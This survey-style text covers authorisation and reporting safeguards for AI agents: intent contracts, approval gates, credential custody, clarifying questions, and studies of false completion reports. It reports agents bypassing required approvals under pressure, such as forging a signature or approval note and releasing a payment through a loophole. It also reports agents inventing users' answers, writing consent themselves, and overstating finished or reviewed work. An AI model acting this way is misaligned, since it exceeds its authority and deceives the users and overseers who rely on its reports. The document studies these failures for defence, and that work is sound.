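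Intent contracts make a run easier to audit. In the tests with the original wording, the agents changed 56 objects, and each was named in the goal of the contract that led to the change. A reviewer can therefore find an unauthorised target by comparing the goals with the user's messages. The advantage over reviewing commands is limited, because the commands usually named their targets too. One exception was a script that selected its targets with a filter, so the command did not include their names.

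The study used one pair of models and ran each request once per arrangement, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It also tested only agents that were trying to help, so it doesn't show whether the design would stop an agent that deliberately misled the executor.

### Missing approvals and pressure to finish

Users can't always authorise what they ask an agent to do. For example, a payment may need a finance director's signature, and the employee who asks an agent to send it can't waive that rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking such a rule and nobody is available to approve an exception.

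In each of the benchmark's 97 workplace scenarios, the rule appears either in an internal document or in the user's request. The agent ran once under ordinary conditions and once under pressure to finish. In the pressure run, it had instructions not to stop until the task was done, and the harness made it continue up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over 12 open models.

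| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary conditions | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the trace before the agent first used a work tool. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. The study included no proprietary models and used only one harness, so the averages may not apply to other agents.

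In one run, a research payment had one of the two signatures it needed. The agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer, but the tool rejected the attempt. After two prompts from the harness to continue, the agent released the payment through an option reserved for payments that a bank had returned, and the tool accepted this. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the same model didn't make the payment, even after six prompts to continue.

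This suggests repeating important limits on authority in the user's request or the prompt that the harness builds from it. The contract should also state that an instruction to finish a task does not grant permission. Agents under pressure still broke 8.5% of the rules that users had stated, so important approvals also need a gate.

The gate has to get its evidence from a source the agent can't write to. In another run, an agent added a false note to a regulatory document saying that the finance director had approved it by email, and the tool accepted the document. A gate that only checked for an approval note would have accepted it too. The gate should check for an approval recorded under the approver's own login. For a deployment, the approval should also name the version of the code.

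### Credential scope and custody

A gate can miss a misuse of credentials, so it helps to limit what each credential can do (its scope) and who holds it (its custody). For the staging deployment, a suitable token would allow deployments to that one project, block deletions, and expire soon after the task.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to set such limits. A separate program holds a different key for each service, and the agent never sees the keys. A person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Before each action, the program checks the mandate and, where necessary, sends the request to the person's phone for approval. A mandate that covered only domain changes would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, provided no older token was still on the machine. The design has no full implementation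 yet, and each service would have to support it or work through an intermediary.

Kenney and colleagues tested an arrangement that is closer to current practice. The agent names a connection, such as "GitHub", and a trusted part of the system adds the secret to the request after it has left the agent's environment. The secret goes only to the address configured for that connection. All 16 checks gave the expected result. For example, a GitHub request succeeded, and the token did not appear in the agent's environment, in the file locations they searched, or in requests to other sites. But this was a small test of the researchers' own product, and it did not include a deliberate attack.

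Hiding a secret from an agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. If the PocketOS agent had been able to use a full-access Railway connection by name, it could have deleted the volume without ever seeing the token. Kenney and colleagues make the same point with risk ratings based on their own judgement. On a scale up to 25, they lower the rating for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the rating for connections with too much access only from 20 to 15.

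A central store of secrets is also a target for attackers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a breach at Railway in October 2026 in which an attacker obtained and decrypted customer variables, which often hold passwords and keys, from up to about 100,000 workspaces. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from such a breach because many will have expired before the attacker can use them.

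Safeguards in the service itself help even when every other check fails. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. An unauthorised deletion would still violate the contract, but the user would have time to undo it.

### Refusing a user who has supplied enough

An authorisation check can also fail by blocking work that the user has clearly permitted. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this problem by secretly adding a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The user had authorised the main task but not the addition. The agent completed the main task in 27 of 30 runs with intent contracts, and in 16 of 30 with the reviewer that saw the goal and quotation. It did not carry out the extra request under either check.

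The reviewer could only accept or refuse a whole command, so it had to refuse any command that mixed authorised and unauthorised work. In 13 runs, the planner never submitted the authorised part alone. The executor could do the permitted part and leave out the rest. A gate without an executor can get a similar result if its refusal message identifies the part that lacks permission and includes an instruction to resubmit the rest.

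Unfinished-Bench includes versions of its tasks in which the action is permitted, to check for excessive caution. The model gpt-oss-20b took that action least often and frequently used no work tools, so Lee and colleagues attribute some of its apparent compliance to a failure to do the job.

Suppose the user writes "Deploy this build to `shop-staging` with the `web-team` account". If the account query returns `web-team` and the project's list allows that account to deploy, this check passes. The agent doesn't need to ask "Are you sure you want me to use `web-team`?", and users who often see unnecessary questions may start to approve them without reading them.

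The permission should last until something relevant changes. If the upload fails because of a network fault, the agent can check that nothing has changed and try again without asking. It needs to ask again if the retry would use another account, go to another project, or delete something first.

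## Checking that required user input was obtained

Clause D3 of the deployment contract blocks the deploy command unless the user chose the target project. Anyone writing such a clause first has to decide which inputs must come from the user.

### Three sources of missing input

| Where the input comes from | Deployment example | What the agent should do | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository or the machine | The command that builds the application | Look it up | Asking the user, or guessing without looking |
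| A reasonable assumption | The wording of a new log message | Choose, and mention the choice in the report | Leaving the choice out of the report |
| Only the user | The target project | Ask, and wait for the answer | Treating an old setting as the user's choice |

The repository can contain a value without settling the question. A configuration file that names `shop-staging` may show only where somebody deployed last time.

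Approvals always belong in the last row, including permission to use a particular credential.

### Deciding whether to ask

The choice between guessing and asking is a simple case of what decision theory calls the value of information. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, and Q the cost of interrupting the user. If the guess is wrong, someone notices in time with probability d and undoes it at cost R. Otherwise the mistake causes harm H. The expected cost of a wrong guess is then

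L = dR + (1 − d)H

and the agent should ask when pL > Q.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent thinks the user means `shop-staging`, but there is a 10% chance the user means `shop-demo`, which the sales team shows to customers. Undoing a wrong deployment takes 15 minutes, and there is an 80% chance that someone notices in time. If nobody does, the mistake spoils a customer demonstration, which the team values at 300 minutes of work. The expected loss from a wrong guess is therefore L = 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 300 = 72 minutes, and the average loss from guessing is 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 minutes. If answering a question takes the user 3 minutes, the agent should ask. If someone always noticed in time, guessing would lose only 1.5 minutes on average, and the agent could proceed and disclose its assumption.

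The agent's own estimate of p is the weak point in this calculation, because an agent that has misread a request may still be very confident in its guess. It is safer for the contract's author to do the calculation in advance for each type of decision and list the inputs that the agent must request. The calculation doesn't apply to approvals. If a payment needs the finance director's approval, the agent must obtain it even if there is a 99% chance that the director would agree.

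### What missing information costs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well nine recent models obtain missing requirements and build software from them. Its 100 tasks are based on real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements. After the agent finishes asking, the benchmark copies the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wanted. The runs are separate because the questions in the second run could reveal requirements that the agent had missed.

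GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on both parts, with 67% of tasks passed and 87.5% for its answers. The other models passed between 39% and 63% of tasks and scored between 71.8% and 84.3% for their answers. The researchers also tested two models with no client contact and with the full requirements from the start:

| Model | Tasks passed with no client contact | With clarification | With full requirements |
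|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Clarification closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. These gains may be larger than in ordinary work because the acceptance tests depend on details an agent can hardly guess, such as how to start the program and what output it produces. The instructions also required the agents to clarify such details, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would ask unprompted.

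Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. Depending on the model, they answered questions incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, they explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed its tests.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared missing information with ambiguous information. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete version, and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of a sales-report task names the authoritative data source, the version with ambiguous context refers to "available sources", and the version with missing context gives no guidance on sources. Five models ran in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed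 the task and respected every constraint in the complete version, even those it had never seen.

| Version of the task | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
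| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, most agents failed to complete the task, which a user would probably notice. When a constraint was missing, they completed as many tasks as usual but nearly always broke the constraint. The zero in the last row is partly due to the scoring, since the agents could not know the rule unless they asked.

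The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run where the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the agent would get a full answer and use it perfectly, which the SWE-Clar results suggest is optimistic.

The estimate for missing constraints is low mostly because agents seldom asked. No run in that version succeeded, so the whole gain of 3.2 points comes from substituted results. If those results averaged 76.5%, as on the complete tasks, agents asked in only about 4% of runs. The same calculation for missing goals gives about 32%. Agents seem to ask much more often when they don't know what to do than when they might be about to break a rule. A contract therefore has to list the approvals and limits that the agent must ask about.

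The harness also affected how often agents asked. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

### When agents ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each model 100 times on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where the models asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's 50%. The sessions covered only seven tasks, and newer models may behave differently.

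In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent asked for it. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On short tasks that used various online tools, agents that were told the goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of tasks. This fell to 50% when they were told at the 30% point and to 39% at the 70% point, about the same as the 40% they solved without being told. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer.

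The paper's abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but its results for code repair contradict this:

| Missing information | Solved when it arrived at the 10% point | At the 90% point | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 86% | 71% | 46% |
| Input | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint | 81% | 68% | 56% |

These figures come from only 18 task variants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a late answer about code can still be useful, probably because the agent can revise what it has written, while an answer about the target project has to arrive before the deployment.

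### Which questions help

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) removed information from GitHub issues and let a model ask about it before a coding agent started work. A simulated user answered from the original issue. The agent solved 22.4% of 250 issues without questions and 41.6% when given the full issue. When GPT-5 asked the questions, averaging 5.1 per issue, the agent solved 35.6%. With CLARITI, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, it solved 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions. That is only three more issues than with GPT-5, so CLARITI's main benefit is that it asks fewer questions.

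The training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a typical user could answer. For example, a user can copy and share a stack trace, but few users would know the execution order of a program's middleware. Removing the reward for answerable questions reduced success to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Success also levelled off as the number of questions grew.

CLARITI wrote its questions from the issue text alone. A coding agent with access to the repository could answer some of them itself, for example by checking which version of a library the project uses. It would still need to ask the user for an error message from a customer's machine.

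### A guess that passes every test

A small self-published experiment shows what can happen when an agent doesn't ask the user. A developer built a repository in which two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse, share a function that interprets priorities. The agent gets a ticket to add an "expedite" priority. In one version of the repository, the ticket and a policy file limit this priority to returns, so the agent should change only the returns queue. In another version, they allow it across the whole platform, so the agent should change the shared function. In a third version, nothing indicates which change is right.

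Both changes are small, but either could be a mistake. Changing the shared function might alter how the warehouse handles its orders, and changing only the returns queue might duplicate a rule that should apply everywhere. For the third version, the developer decided in advance that the agent must ask who the new priority is for and then stop. The prompt included an instruction to use a question tool if the agent could not justify an implementation.

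When the ticket determined which change was right, the agents made that change in all 12 runs of the first round and all six runs of a later round. The third version had nine runs, three for each of three combinations of model and agent program. In five runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice in the returns queue and twice in the shared function. All four changes passed every test, including tests that the developer ran on a clean copy of the repository.

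No test could have identified the right choice, because writing one means making the decision that the ticket left open. A test that required the warehouse queue to reject "expedite" would fail the shared change, and a test that required the queue to accept it would fail the local one. The developer's tests therefore checked only that existing behaviour still worked, and it did. The four changes may even have been what a real user wanted. The agents failed by choosing without any basis, and only the trace can show this.

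All nine runs used the same invented ticket, so the result doesn't show that agents in general ask five times out of nine. One combination asked every time and the other two each asked once in three runs, but the combinations differed in model, program and settings, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference. Even if the nine runs were independent samples of typical agent behaviour, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 86%. Asking first was this developer's policy, and a team that can easily reverse such a change might accept a guess that the agent discloses.

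### Evidence that the user answered

A check on required input needs evidence of four things:

| Condition | Evidence | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The question reached the user | A record that the interface displayed it | The agent's request to ask it |
| The user answered it | A message or selection that the user submitted, linked to that question | A tool result with no user action behind it |
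| The answer came before the dependent action | The answer's position in the trace | An answer that arrived after the upload started |
| The action used the answer | The project in the deploy command is the one the user chose | The agent's statement that it followed the answer |

For the deployment, the four conditions combine into one formula:

∀i [deploy(i, x) → ∃q, a (q < a < i ∧ shown(q) ∧ answer(a, q, x) ∧ ¬∃k (a < k < i ∧ change(k)))]

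Here deploy(i, x) means the agent requests a deployment to project x at position i. The interface displayed the question at position q, and the user answered it with x at position a. The last part, change(k), covers a user who names a different project after answering.

If the user named the project in the original request, the agent doesn't need to ask, and D3 accepts that message directly. The record of the question matters most for short replies such as "yes" or "the second one", which can't be interpreted without the question the user saw.

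According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, the SDK calls a function in the developer's application when the model asks a question, and pauses the run until the function returns. The application can record evidence of user input in this function, which displays the question, collects the user's selection and returns it to the model. An error could make the function return an answer that nobody gave, so the application should log the display and the selection as separate events.

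The fourth condition is easiest to check when the question offers exact project names as options, because the harness can then compare the selected name with the one in the command. If the user types "the usual place" instead, the agent should reply with an exact name and ask for confirmation. Some answers have no single value to compare. For example, if the user says that only approved cancellations qualify for a refund, checking the condition requires testing whether the program follows that rule.

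### Silence, defaults and text written by the agent

A trace can contain what looks like a user's answer when the user never gave one. Baillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reports that the question tool in the coding tool Cursor sometimes returned the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" although nobody had skipped anything. In eight tests where Baillie submitted no answer, the message appeared after anywhere from 18 minutes to more than three hours. In another case, it appeared while Baillie was filling in the answers, and the agent never received them.

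Cursor's staff confirmed the bug in the same thread. When a connection dropped, the program recorded an empty result for the unanswered question and reported that the user had skipped it. Since version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting. In traces from affected versions, a checker can't distinguish a real skip from a dropped connection. It should not accept either as the user's choice of a project.

Defaults can be even harder to detect. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user describes an agent that chose its own answer after 60 seconds without a reply. Anthropic has since made Claude Code's questions wait by default, but users can still set a time limit. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* explains that when the limit expires, the program uses whichever option was already selected. That option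 could be a valid project name that arrives before the deployment and matches the command, so the harness needs to record whether a person or a timer submitted it.

Sometimes the agent writes the user's answer itself. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking an agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors still in it and later insisted that Dwyer had written the message. *Edward James Young's Shortform* quotes a session in which an agent asked whether to commit some changes, and the text "Yes, please commit" followed, although the user had not typed it. The user interrupted before the agent changed anything.

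Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that this problem differs from both hallucination and missing permission limits. An agent can be allowed to deploy on request and still be wrong about who made the request. A check should identify the sender from the harness's record of where the text came from, since neither the text's wording nor the agent's own account is reliable. This works only if the harness labels the sender correctly.

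The label "user" may also cover messages that no person submitted. In the timing experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information in synthetic user messages written to sound natural. A harness can insert other messages in the same way, such as a prompt to continue. The log should distinguish these from messages that a person submitted.

### Runs with nobody to answer

Developers often leave agents to work overnight or on a schedule, and a question can then stop the run for hours. In the Cursor forum thread *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a user reported that sessions seemed to freeze. Cursor's staff explained that the agent pauses until the user answers or skips its question.

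The simplest remedy is to collect the required inputs before the user leaves. The harness can compare the request with the contract's list and prompt the user for anything missing. Some requirements will still emerge later. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

If a question arises during the run, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the deployment, it can build and test the application, then stop before the upload and put the question in its report. A rule that relies on a confirmation dialogue should block the action when nobody is there to confirm it.

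The user can also answer in advance, for example by writing "Deploy to `shop-staging` if the tests pass, and otherwise stop". The user has still made the choice, and the harness can check the condition.

A time limit is reasonable for choices that the agent may make itself. But Claude Code has one time limit setting for all its questions, so a limit that is harmless for the wording of a log message could also determine the target project. A gate on the deploy command can prevent this by rejecting answers submitted by the timer.

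### When agents ask too much

Users also complain about agents that ask too many questions, and this is hard to measure. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, propose a measure called average turns to clarify:

ATC = (1/|R|) Σ Turn(r)

R is the set of missing requirements that the agent clarified, and Turn(r) is the conversation turn in which it clarified r. If an agent clarifies three requirements in turns 1, 1 and 4, its score is 2. Lower scores are better. Among the eleven agents tested, all based on older models, scores ranged from 1.49 to 2.40.

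The measure can reward poor questioning. It counts turns, so ten questions in one message count the same as one. It also ignores requirements that the agent never clarified, so an agent that clarifies only one of five requirements, but does so in its first turn, gets the best possible score of 1. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the share of requirements clarified.

The number of questions an agent asks can also be misleading. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked in 52% of sessions, but every one of those sessions had something missing. Some of the gaps were harmless, so a few questions may have been unnecessary, but the ask rate alone can't show which.

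Checking each question in the trace is more useful. A question was avoidable if the user had already answered it, if the agent could have found the answer in the repository, or if the contract allowed the agent to assume an answer. Counting avoidable questions after the run is safer than blocking them, because an agent that can't ask may guess.

The agent can also save the user time by stating its assumptions alongside a necessary question. For example, it could ask, "Should I deploy to `shop-staging` or `shop-demo`? I'll use the latest build and keep the current settings unless you want something else." The user only has to choose where to deploy, but can still correct the assumptions.

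## How agents report steps they did not complete

Under clause D4 of the deployment contract, a report is sent back if the agent says the new version is running but has no server response to show it. That statement would be a false completion report, meaning a claim that the agent completed a step, or that the step succeeded, when the record contradicts or doesn't support that claim.

Suppose the deploy command times out and the agent checks nothing afterwards. Its closing message could contain any of these statements:

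| Statement | What it is |
|---|---|
| "The deploy command timed out, and I don't know whether the new version is running." | An accurate report of an unfinished task |
| "The new version is running." | A false completion report |
| "Searches will be faster because the query uses an index", when the query doesn't use one | A mistake about the code |

The second statement is a false completion report even if the deployment succeeded, because the agent had no grounds for making it. The third would become one if the agent falsely added that it had measured the improvement.

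A false report is deceptive only if the agent knows it is false and intends to mislead the user. Comparing reports with traces can show that they disagree, but it can't establish intent.

### Kinds of false claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified agents' false and unsupported claims in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' dataset of real command-line sessions. They started with 1,221 episodes that the earlier study of developers' objections had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept only cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error.

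This produced 395 claims from 297 cases. An agent may apologise for an error it didn't make, so the researchers also compared each claim with the record. They could not confirm or refute 56 from the record, which left 339 to classify. Two researchers coded these independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 across the eleven subtypes.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
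| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | Reports 14 pending tasks when the folder contains 10 |
| | Past actions | 13 | Says it added a tooltip to seven places, but one has only the import |
| | Check results | 21 | Reports "All clean" from linter output that shows only that the linter ran |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | Says that the user's HTML came from a different component |
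| | Wrong object | 13 | Edits a settings list and reports the change as made to another part of the interface |
| | Wrong version or state | 12 | Says a fix is in a pull request that merged before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | Updates one form and overlooks other controls on the same page |
| | Conditions handled | 71 | Raises a default limit to 20,000, but the interface still requests 100 results |
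| | Partial result as proof | 56 | Tests a plugin with a mock client and says it will start normally, but it hangs |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Causes | 25 | Blames one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| | Technical rules | 17 | Says a tool omits a message in one mode, although the user's output shows it |

Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339. The faulty explanations category is broader than false completion reports because it also includes some mistakes about how code behaves.

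In many of these cases, the agent did real work but claimed to have achieved more than it had. Only 13 claims were wrong about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. A checker that only searched the trace for the relevant command would therefore accept many of the false claims.

The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents invented actions, such as when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened.

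### The wrong repository and the old server

In one case, an agent had to update a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated.

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again, which also left the pull request unchanged, before it found the mistake and pushed to the contributor's copy. It then confirmed that the pull request pointed to the merged commit and had no conflicts. The same check after the first push would have revealed the problem. The tests could not detect it because the code they checked was fine.

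In another case, an agent pushed a fix to production and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". The server had passed its health check, but the health check result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

D4 would catch this error on the staging server because it requires a response with the new version number, whereas a clause that accepted any successful health check would miss it. Yang and colleagues classify the first case as overstated completeness and the second as evidence from the wrong version, but both agents relied on a real success that didn't show what they claimed.

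### The cost of follow-up

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases from the first report until the user and the agent stopped working on the problem. The average case took 4.29 user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were 3 turns, 19 calls and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than about 32 minutes.

These figures include repairs that the user would have needed even if the report had been accurate, such as pushing the changes to the right repository. They exclude the time between the agent's message and the user's next one, when the user might be reading the report or testing the software.

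Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. The rate was still 30.7% after excluding the messages that first challenged a claim. Part of the difference may come from the software failing, since the comparison messages were not matched by problem.

Nobody knows how much harm false reports have done when users believed them. In the deployment case, a user who trusted the health check might have closed the incident while customers were still using the faulty version.

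### How often reports contain false claims

In the classified sample, 69.3% of claims overstated success. The sample can't show how common false reports are among all reports, because every case in it started with a disputed claim.

To measure prevalence, Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions at random, whether or not the user had complained, and took one report from each where possible. Excluding unsuitable reports left 435. One researcher compared these with the session records and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. They also used the sample to test an automatic detector, FaithDetector.

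The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 42%, accounting only for random variation. Yang and colleagues limit the result to these reports rather than the whole dataset, partly because reports from long sessions were less likely to be selected. Claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the record did not count against a report, so the real share may be higher.

The 37% figure also gives small and serious errors the same weight. One wrong file count is enough to include a report, and the 409 reports that the researchers used to test their detector contained 2,356 claims that the record could confirm or refute, or nearly six per report.

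The rate is much lower under a stricter standard. In a separate analysis of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and their own coding work, the researchers found that agents severely oversold their success in about 1.8% of sessions. A language model looked for overselling and marked a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if an untested change went live with a claim that it worked. A second model then argued against each severe verdict.

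In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and committed a file that listed these choices as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The 1.8% figure is probably an undercount. The researchers counted a case as severe only if the transcript could prove it, and they found it hard to detect agents that misled users by leaving something out.

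### Claims of a complete review

Real sessions are a poor way to compare models because developers use different models for different work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on the same five tasks, in a benchmark called OverclaimBench. The agents had to plan a software team's next work period from its backlog, review mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

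The tasks were long but feasible. Each set of files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The prompts did not pressure agents to claim success, and they asked for an account of what the review had covered.

The benchmark scores what an agent read separately from what it claims to have read. A program counts a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents. Claude Opus 4.8 then compares the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and decides whether the agent admits the gap, leaves it out, or falsely claims to have read everything. An agent that skips half the files and says so therefore scores badly on coverage but has not misled the user.

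Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The last three columns of the table show what agents reported in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
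| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
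| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The headline result, that 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading, combines the last two columns, which call for different contract clauses. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed full coverage falsely, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. D4's form would not catch that omission because it is not a false completion report. A contract for reviews would also need a clause requiring the agent to list what it left out.

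The researchers planted defects in the files to test whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, so the false claim does not itself cause the misses. But a user who reads the admission knows that the review may have missed defects.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased file coverage, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models.

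The rates are specific to long reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. However, the coverage measure is generous, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

### False reports from builders and the agents they build

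Large failures don't always come with false reports. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with their development records. These records included the builders' actions, the finished software and the feedback from test cases.

On tasks that required a new agent, 6 of 42 final reports claimed a completion that the record contradicted. On tasks that required a better score from an existing agent, 3 of 19 did. All nine of these reports claimed success, and the records did not contradict any report that admitted partial failure.

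Most of the new agents were poor, with an average score of 11.2 out of 100 on hidden test cases. Few reports were false, perhaps partly because the builders could see only a few practice cases. Eleven builds scored at least 90 on these cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder can therefore accurately report that its agent passes the practice cases even though the agent fails at its job.

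The combined rate of about 15% is compatible with the 37% in real sessions because Wang and colleagues counted only claims of completion that the record contradicted, while Yang and colleagues also counted unsupported claims and errors in details. AI agents helped label the AgentSWE failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

Some of the agents that the builders delivered also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs that added features to an existing agent and delivered a result, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required types of output empty in every hidden case but reported that its run was complete. A contract that covers only the coding agent's closing message would miss these reports, because they come from the software that the coding agent wrote.

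### A test that was waiting for permission

A false report can also come from a summary that the harness generates. Explyt, which sells a coding agent for JetBrains editors, describes Codex bug report 41626, from August 2026. The agent had asked for permission to run a hardware test that suspended and resumed the machine, but the user never gave it. The automatic session summary later listed the HDMI suspend and resume test as passed and the task as complete.

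The agent followed the correct procedure by asking. The risk is that a user or another agent resuming the work will read only the summary and never run the test. A checker that reads the trace should be able to detect that the request still has no result.

Explyt's account is second-hand and comes from an article promoting Explyt's own product, so it is evidence that users report such failures but doesn't show how often they occur. The article also describes the opposite error, in which Codex committed some files correctly and then listed them as uncommitted. This error gives the agent no obvious advantage, which suggests that some reports are inaccurate because the agent lost track of its work.

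### Proposed causes

Some explanations concern the tools and the harness, and others concern the model's training. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns success without doing anything | A test runner matched no tests and exited normally, and Copilot told the user that all tests had passed | The tool's maintainers confirmed the cause and fixed it |
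| The agent writes a command as text and the harness never runs it | A Claude Code user's log contained no results for the commands | Documented in a user's report |
| A summary uses outdated information | The Codex suspend and resume test | Explyt's interpretation |
| The model can't fit all the material in its context window | Agents made false claims in OverclaimBench although the files fitted | Not necessary for false claims |
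| Training rewards reports that look successful | OpenAI's account of an older model, and a related result from a simulator | Untested in these studies of coding agents |
| Training tasks don't separate doing the work from claiming to have done it | No direct evidence | Conjecture |

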